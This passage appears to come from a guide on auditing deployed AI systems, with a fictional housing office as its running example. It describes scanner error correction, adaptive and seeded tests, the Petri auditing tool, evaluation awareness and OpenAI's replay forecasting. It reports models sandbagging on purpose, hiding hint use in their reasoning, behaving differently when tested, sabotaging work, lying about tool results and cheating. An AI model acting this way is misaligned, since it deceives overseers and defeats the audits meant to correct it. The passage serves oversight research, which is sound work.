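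The formula can't be used if the scanner is no better than chance, because sensitivity plus specificity is then 1 and the denominator is zero. It also gives a negative rate when the scanner flags fewer transcripts than expected from false alarms alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers, which a language model had sorted into similar and not similar. The model's specificity was 0.968, so any flagged rate below 3.2% would have given a negative result, and the study set such results to zero. Such a zero means that the scanner can't distinguish the true rate from zero. There may still be cases. If a scanner flags nothing, as with the coffee brand's ordering agent, the correction can't recover the defects the scanner missed.

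Finally, the error rates have to fit the transcripts under study. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when real cases are more or less common than in the validation set, as long as the scanner's accuracy depends only on whether a case is real. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that this condition can fail. In the study, language models graded the answers that two other models gave to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look clearly worse. If the housing office replaces its model in June, the auditor should validate the scanner separately on drafts from before and after the change.

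### The airline study in more detail

Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on 50 airline customer-service tasks. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse, since either pattern can indicate a faulty task. They used their findings to write a rubric, had two language models apply it, and then checked every task by hand.

The two models found 92% and 96% of the 25 faulty tasks that the researchers identified by hand. However, only 66% and 73% of the tasks the models flagged were faulty. A team at Amazon had also reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand and agreed with the researchers on 41 of them.

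The average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% almost entirely because 25 faulty tasks, which agents could hardly ever pass, were dropped. If all tasks count equally, those 25 must have averaged only 1.6%. The rubric was applied only to failed runs, so it could not find tasks that wrongly passed an agent. The 40.0% may therefore be somewhat too high, although the original 20.8% was clearly too low.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer was instructed to push for something the airline's policy doesn't allow, such as a refund they weren't entitled to. These customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on a language model's labels for only 13 tasks, but an airline choosing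 between the two models would want to know about a gap that large.

### Objections to log analysis

Some critics say that bad tests should be replaced with better ones. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Their reply is convincing for cases such as coding agents that looked up the official fix in a project's history, which Mohl and colleagues also found, but less so for the airline tasks, where a careful review before the test could have caught many of the faults. An auditor of a deployed system can't avoid the problem by designing a better test, because she has to examine what has already happened.

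Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that gets the right result by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut may not carry over. For an auditor, whether outcomes are enough depends on the claim she is testing. She can test "fewer than 0.1% of issued decisions are wrong" without knowing how the assistant reached those decisions. Outcomes aren't enough to test "caseworkers review every draft", because a decision may be right even though nobody reviewed it.

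The most serious objection to using AI models to read logs is that they make errors too, so the auditor still relies on AI that may be wrong. They also cost money that she could spend on more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that a few readings cost less than running the agent again.

They are probably right about the cost, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. The readers in the airline study missed few faulty tasks. Mohl and colleagues, who made little effort to optimise their scanners, found that recall ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the fault. Better scanners are surely possible, but the range is too wide for an auditor to assume that a scanner works because a similar one did. The reply succeeds only if she measures her own scanner's errors on the behaviour and logs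 she is auditing.

### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be valuable evidence when the log includes it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly. An auditor who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was bad at physics.

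A model's written reasoning is also text it generates, and it may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the model, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

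Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models with public weights hints that suggested wrong answers, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model gave the suggested answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor who saw only the answers would therefore have missed most of the signs.

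Young used keyword matching to detect mentions of the hint, which has the same weaknesses here as it did with refusals. It would count a model that wrote "the professor is wrong" as mentioning the hint, but miss one that referred to "the person asking". Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer even without the hint.

Written reasoning seems to be more informative when a model can't do the task without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports this pattern across eleven models, though its experiment on further training used only one model family and simple hints. An auditor may therefore learn more from the reasoning logged for a multi-step calculation of rent support than from the reasoning logged for a snap judgement about whether an applicant seems credible.

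An auditor can usually get better evidence from what the reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that it will ignore the second payslip, and the draft then omits that income, she has a strong lead. If the reasoning never mentions an applicant's nationality, that is only weak evidence that nationality made no difference. To find out, she would have to test pairs of applications that differ only in nationality.

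## Designing targeted and adversarial tests

Submitting two applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality is a targeted test. The auditor controls the situation, so she can change only one feature and see whether it causes the failure. She can also try situations that haven't arisen yet, such as a rent limit that takes effect next month. She could do neither by watching caseworkers or reading logs.

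She can't learn from a test how often a situation occurs. Suppose the assistant gets 40% of her test applications wrong when the tenant has three jobs. That is a conditional failure rate, the share of applications of that kind that the system gets wrong. If one applicant in a thousand has three jobs, the office will make few of these errors, but she needs the logs to find out how common such applicants are.

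### From a lead to a test

The best leads tend to come from people who use the system or live with its results. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, cite research in which everyday users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that appear only in particular contexts. At the housing office, the auditor might turn her leads into tests like this:

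| Lead | Test | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| A workaround: a caseworker retypes the income when a tenant has two jobs | The same income on one payslip and split across two | Both drafts give the correct total |
| A cluster in the logs: caseworkers often edit drafts for self-employed tenants | Invented accounts covering a month, a quarter and a year | Weekly income within £1 of an expert's figure |
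| A complaint: a tenant says the office ignored her change of address | Applications with an old and a new address, in either order | The draft uses the rent for the new address |
| An incident: a letter contained another tenant's medical details | Two applications at the same moment, each with an unmistakable invented detail | Neither detail appears in the other letter |

She writes the pass rule before she sees any drafts. Otherwise, if a draft has the right amount but the wrong reason, she may judge it according to what she already believes about the assistant. An expert should also work out each correct answer without seeing the draft. The plan needs to include the number of runs and how she will count one that crashes. Owotogbe and colleagues add that auditors should justify whatever they exclude and record the version, main settings and known limits of any testing tool.

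### Paired inputs

To test for the effect of nationality, the auditor writes an application for an invented tenant with a certain rent, income and family, then a second that differs only in nationality. But other features usually change along with nationality. A different residence permit, for example, may change what the tenant is entitled to, so the auditor has to pick nationalities with the same entitlement. If she also changes the name, she won't know whether the name or the nationality affected the result, but she can test names with separate pairs.

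The assistant's drafts vary from run to run, so some pairs will differ by chance. Suppose she runs 100 different pairs and the outcomes differ in 15. The assistant refuses only the foreign applicant in 12 of those and only the other applicant in three. Chance alone should produce about as many differences in each direction. If nationality made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of an effect, though it would be much weaker if she had tried twenty nationalities and reported only this one.

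She should use 100 different tenants. If she ran one pair 100 times, she would learn little about anyone except that one invented tenant.

A failed pair shows that a feature caused the error but not which part of the system produced it. The assistant may leave out the second payslip because the model fails to use it, or because the software that reads scanned documents never passed it on. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend checking selected failures across the data, the model, the software and the people involved. Here the auditor could type the second payslip in as plain text. If the draft is then correct, the document-reading software probably caused the error.

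### Cases at the edge of the rules

Suppose rent support stops at a weekly income of £500. An assistant that handles incomes of £300 and £900 correctly may still go wrong near the limit, so the auditor tests £499, £500 and £501. The right answer at exactly £500 depends on whether the rule covers incomes "below £500" or "up to £500". The auditor also tests date limits, such as an application that arrives on the last day of the month, and combinations of rules, such as a tenant who earns £520, of which the office should ignore £30.

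The auditor can test next year's limits the same way before any real tenant depends on the answer. She loads them into the test copy and checks whether the assistant still applies the old figure.

Experts are most likely to disagree about edge cases. If two experienced caseworkers read the rule differently, there is no agreed right answer, so the assistant can't fail the test. The auditor should take the case out of the pass rate and report the ambiguity to the office, which may already be deciding such cases inconsistently.

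Passing every case in a small test set does not rule out a substantial failure rate. If the auditor draws 20 cases at random from those near the limit and the assistant gets all 20 right, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The auditor can also infer little about the office's overall error rate from a 30% failure rate near the limit, because most tenants have incomes far from £500.

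### Seeded errors

To test whether reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes, the auditor plants drafts with known errors in the ordinary queue. A block after the approval step stops any letter that still contains a planted error, and at the end someone checks the list of planted drafts to confirm that none reached a tenant.

There is little evidence of this kind. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, did not test how well reviewers perform, but it calls for tests of their actual decisions.

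The errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones. The auditor can copy the kinds of mistake she found in the logs, in roughly the same proportions, and keep them rare. If a fifth of the drafts contain errors, caseworkers will notice and start reading more carefully than usual. The office can tell staff that testing will happen in the coming months without saying when. It should also promise not to discipline anyone over the results, or caseworkers will warn each other.

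Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used the same design to test AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, since a missing payslip leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but an auditor should, because a caseworker who changes every draft will catch every planted error and also spoil many correct decisions.

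Suppose caseworkers catch 28 of 40 seeded errors. That is 70%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The auditor would need several hundred seeded errors to tell a good branch from a slightly better one. She can still draw a useful conclusion from 40, because even at 82%, nearly one error in five would get past the review.

An auditor also has to know whether a missed error ever reached a human reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If an auditor planted a flaw among the flagged transcripts and nobody caught it, the most likely reason would be that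 the transcript wasn't selected for review. To test the reviewers, she would have to put the flaw among the 50 they read.

### Adversarial conversations

In an adversarial test, the tester tries to make the system fail. An applicant might use the free-text box on the housing form to press for a payment that the rules don't allow. The auditor can write several such applications, with different kinds of pressure, and require that the assistant propose the same amount as it does without the pressure.

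People are good at adversarial testing but slow, and many of their attempts fail. Park and colleagues had 71 people try to provoke failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with little change. An auditor should probably use the agents' suggestions but judge the results herself, at least until she has checked how accurate the agents' judgements are.

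Auditors can also automate the whole conversation. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. A run has four steps:

1. A person writes a short instruction describing a behaviour or situation to explore.
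2. An auditor model turns it into a scenario. It plays the user and, in the standard version, also makes up the results of any tools that the target tries to use.
3. The target, the model under test, responds, and the auditor model adapts its next move, often over dozens of turns.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the behaviour, for example from 1 to 10.

### How reliable Petri is

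Petri can find serious problems, but people still have to read the transcripts it produces. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who also read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's judge had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. This was an easy test because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

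*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It used 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily admit to, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 30.9% when it also had Petri's transcripts. The transcripts helped a lot with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its score on an animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37. The study used Petri's first version with its standard instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, so 30.9% is not a fair figure for the current tool.

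Scores depend heavily on the set-up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here meant finding unintended workarounds for impossible coding tasks. They tried four combinations of auditor and target model. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration cut the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two combinations already scored near the bottom of the scale. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a similar test raised the score in all four, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

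The auditor model in that condition received both the transcripts and the abstract of the paper describing the similar test, so that comparison alone could not separate their effects. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract without any transcripts, most of the increase remained, which suggests that the increase did not depend mainly on the auditor learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. Three judge models agreed only moderately on the scores, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

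In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a similar tool, SimpleAudit, to measure where such differences come from. On a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, the target model had the largest effect on the score (0.52), as it should, but the choice of auditor (0.28) and judge (0.25) also mattered a great deal. The smallest judge model rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes, compared with about 10% for two larger ones. A single run on a safe model typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale.

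Petri also passed Gautam and colleagues' checks, so it responds to real differences between models. An auditor can use it to search for failures and to compare two models under identical settings, with around ten runs each. She shouldn't report a Petri score of 3.9 as a property of the model.

### Choosing the next test after seeing the last

Good auditors follow up what they find. If the assistant fails on a tenant with two jobs, they would naturally try a tenant with three. This is efficient, but it invalidates ordinary statistical methods, which assume that the auditor chose in advance which tests to run and how many.

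Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of every kind of application. If the auditor tries 20 applications of one kind, the chance of four or more failures is about 1.6%. If she does this for twenty kinds, the chance that at least one of them shows four or more failures is about 27%. False alarms also become more likely if she recalculates a standard significance test after each result and stops as soon as it looks significant. With enough results, she will eventually reject a claim that is true.

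*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after every test. In the simplest version, that factor is the probability of the test result if her suspicion is right, divided by its probability if the claim is true.

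Suppose an auditor is testing the claim, or null hypothesis, that the assistant fails at most 5% of the time on any test she might choose. She suspects she can find a kind of application on which it fails 30% of the time. Each failure multiplies the evidence against the claim by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and each pass multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.737. She rejects the claim when the evidence reaches 20.

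| Test | Result | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant with two payslips | Fail | 6 | 6 |
| Self-employed tenant | Pass | 0.737 | 4.42 |
| Tenant with three payslips | Fail | 6 | 26.5 |

Two failures in three tests give 26.5, so she can stop and reject the claim. Failures in the first two tests would have given 36. If failures come more slowly, she needs more of them to reject the claim. Three within ten tests are enough, as are four within 17.

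The method works because the bets are fair if the claim is true. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.737 = 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow, whichever test she picks next. At a lower failure rate it tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 5%, no matter when she decides to stop.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

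- She fixes the 5%, the 30% and the 20 before the first test.
- She chooses each test using only earlier results, and counts every test she runs, including the dull ones and the repeats.
- She draws each test at random from the kind of application she has chosen. The assistant may always fail on one odd application even if it fails on only 2% of that kind.
- Her pass rule sorts the results correctly. If she wrongly fails one correct draft in twenty, a system that meets the 5% limit will appear to fail nearly 10% of the time, and the average multiplier rises to about 1.25.

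The third condition is the hardest to meet. In Zhou and colleagues' full version, the claim covers every group that makes up at least a fixed share of real use, such as 5%. An auditor who writes her own applications can't be sure that they represent such a group. If she rejects the claim, she has still found a kind of application that the assistant handles badly, but that kind may make up less than 5% of real use.

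She also can't report a failure rate of two in three, or of 30%, because she was searching for failures. Zhou and colleagues say that results from such a search can't be used to test average performance.

The simple version can also miss a false claim. If the worst kind of application fails 10% of the time, the auditor will usually fail to reject the claim because she bet on a 30% failure rate. After ten failures in 100 tests, the evidence against the claim would be close to zero. Zhou and colleagues' best-performing version re-estimates the failure rate as results come in. It also spreads its bets over different starting points, because an auditor may need several attempts to find a weakness.

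A system does not pass just because the evidence stays below 20. To decide whether it passes, Zhou and colleagues add a second test, which examines the claim that the auditor's search will find a weak group. The auditor sets a budget, say 40 tests, and starts counting evidence against this claim only when she reaches that number. They prove that no valid method could do better than chance any earlier. A pass applies only to this particular search, so it provides little assurance if the search was poor.

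In the first of two experiments testing the method, they took 448 science questions and simulated the answers of a system weak in chemistry, repeating each set-up 100 times with at most 250 questions. Searches that adapted to earlier results found the weakness much more often than searches planned in advance, which often passed the faulty system. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the claim after about 15 to 25 questions. When the system had no weakness, no method reported one.

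The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of fact. The researchers set the limit at 83%, and the adaptive search learned to concentrate on the weak types without advance information about which they were. The auditor in both experiments was a program, so nobody yet knows how well the method suits people, who may be tempted to leave out a test they consider a mistake.

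### How tests go wrong

A faulty test can make a system look worse or better than it is. Half of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues examined contained errors that made the agents look worse. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditor model wrote its commands as plain text, so no audit took place. The judges had nothing to read and gave the lowest possible score, which is also the score for perfect behaviour. Auditors should therefore count broken runs separately.

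The auditor can also check that her tests detect a faulty system. Gautam and colleagues ran their tool on models whose ability to refuse requests had been removed. These models scored clearly worse than the normal versions in nearly every comparison. At the housing office, the auditor could load last year's rent limits into the test copy. If the assistant still passes every test, something is wrong with the tests.

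Too little effort in testing produces false reassurance. The success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator rose from 35.5% to 58.0% when it was given a tool that used a second model to write many varied prompts. The models under test were the same, so an audit with the weaker tools would have missed many hidden behaviours that the investigator found with the stronger ones. A report that no failures were found means very little unless it also states the number of attempts, the time spent, and the tools and access the auditors had.

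The tested set-up may also differ from the deployed one. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor model real instructions, tools and code. Their average score for how hard an audit is to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. Slater and colleagues found less reward hacking with a real codebase, and again in three of four combinations when they used Kissane and colleagues' own materials. It's unclear how much realism changes the result, so an auditor can't assume that an artificial set-up gives the same result as the deployed one. Meridian Labs' *petri dish* describes an add-on that avoids part of the problem by running the target model inside its production software, with its real instructions and tools. This also gives the model fewer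 clues that it is being tested, and such clues could change its behaviour.

Finally, teams fit their fixes to the tests they have seen. Suppose the auditor reports that the assistant fails when a tenant has two payslips, and the supplier adds an instruction about tenants with two payslips. The assistant now passes all her old tests but still fails when there are three. The AI practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to repeat successful attacks after a fix, which is reasonable, because otherwise they can't tell whether it worked. The auditor can give the supplier half of her tests and keep the other half, with different numbers of jobs and different layouts. If the assistant then passes 98% of the tests the supplier has seen and 80% of the ones it hasn't, the supplier has mostly fixed the examples it was given rather than the underlying problem.

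## Turning real records into tests

Tests that an auditor writes cover only the situations she thought of. Users bring other situations, and in different proportions, so a system can do well on her tests and badly in use, or the reverse. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The auditor can reduce both problems by building tests from real records. For example, she can replay the opening of a past conversation and have a model generate a new response. She can also edit the record of a failure and rerun it to find the cause.

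### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The model was not necessarily sure of this. It might also consider the possibility during ordinary work, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rate in real use.

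A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. An auditor who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

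AISI has also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, so the result doesn't show how often they do it unprompted.

The most important question for an audit is whether test awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

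A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

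However, an auditor can't correct a test score by assuming that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate, and a false description of the purpose pushed the rate in the opposite direction. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the test measured, which may be why it worked.

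### Replaying conversations to make a forecast

OpenAI has turned replay into a way of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
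2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a scanner for each kind, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same scanners on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

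The fifth step is rare in safety testing. Later events can show everyone how wrong a forecast of 12 violations per 100,000 responses was, but they can't disprove a model's score of 94% on a hand-written test.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were about harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates they found describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

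When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. The model seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

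### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One, which OpenAI already used, is to test new models on "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The other is to assume that each rate will stay the same as it was under the last model.

Replay did better than the challenging prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Much of the gap comes from extremism, where the challenging prompts never produced a failure in any of the models. They therefore gave no direction in the three extremism cases, which counted as misses. Without extremism, replay would be correct in nine of ten cases and the challenging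 prompts in seven.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Replay was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

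The scoring rule affects which errors count most. If a method forecasts a rate *p*, and the behaviour then occurs *K* times in *N* responses, its penalty is

penalty = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is larger when the forecast gave the actual count a lower probability. Common behaviours tend to affect the average most, because a large error in a common behaviour involves many more responses than one in a rare behaviour. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

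| Behaviour | Under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, while assuming the old rate would have missed a threefold rise. But its bad forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average score slightly more than the forecast for lying about tools had improved it. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This occurred about 21 times as often as replay had forecast. In the last three rows, the forecast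 was below the old rate and the actual rate was above it, so OpenAI would have expected these behaviours to become less common when they in fact became more common.

In many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Replay came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. Replay therefore seems most useful for the large changes that matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

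The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later found mistakes in its comparison, and correcting them weakened the result (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say that readers shouldn't treat the final comparison as confirmation.

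Replay can also uncover new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automatic search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. Calculator hacking is the only new kind the team knows of from the period, and it was fairly common, so this one success is little evidence of how many rarer problems the search would miss.

### Where the errors came from

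A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests are then the same as in real use, so a gap between the replayed rate and the real one comes from the environment. The effect of the changed mix of conversations is the gap between replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and replaying it on GPT-5.2's. Written as ratios, the two parts multiply:

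forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual)

Suppose a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses in actual use. Its rate is 10 per 100,000 when the new conversations are replayed and 15 when the old ones are, and the forecast uses the old ones. The changed mix of conversations has raised the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the replay environment has halved it, so the forecast is 0.75 of the actual rate. These two errors partly cancel, which makes the method appear more accurate than it is.

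For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. The fix is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can confirm that it worked.

The choice of conversations still matters. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks, so users may not account for all of the weekly variation. The team now thinks it should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

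An auditor can use the same check. Suppose the housing office plans to replace its model, and she wants to replay September's applications with the new one. She should first replay them with the old model. If income is missing from 1.3% of the original drafts but only 0.4% of the replayed ones, and the samples are large, her set-up probably differs from the office's. She has to find the difference before she can trust any figure for the new model.

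### Public chats and simulated tools

Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of anonymised transcripts. When the team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

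That is too weak to settle a dispute about one category, but it could help a researcher decide where to look. It may also work less well for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT. The scanners for dishonesty use a model's full reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. Without the reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

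Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on what their tools return. If an agent read a file in March and someone has since changed it, running the agent on today's file is a different test. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The team instead had another model simulate the tools' results. To make the results realistic, the team gave that model the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

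The researchers tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. A judge model saw one real ending and one simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about what guessing would produce. The team had strengthened both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds of tuning, but a more capable model might still detect a difference.

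### Failures that replay misses

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Auditors still need targeted and adversarial tests for failures this rare.

Replay also stops after one response, so it can miss a model that refuses at first but complies on the fourth request. In OpenAI's early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials concerned overall rates, not the effect of repeated requests. Old conversations also can't include the requests people will make once a new feature exists.

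The forecasts also depend on the scanners. If the same scanner misses a behaviour both before and after release, a forecast of zero will look perfect even though the behaviour occurs. Scanners that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

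### Editing a record to find a cause

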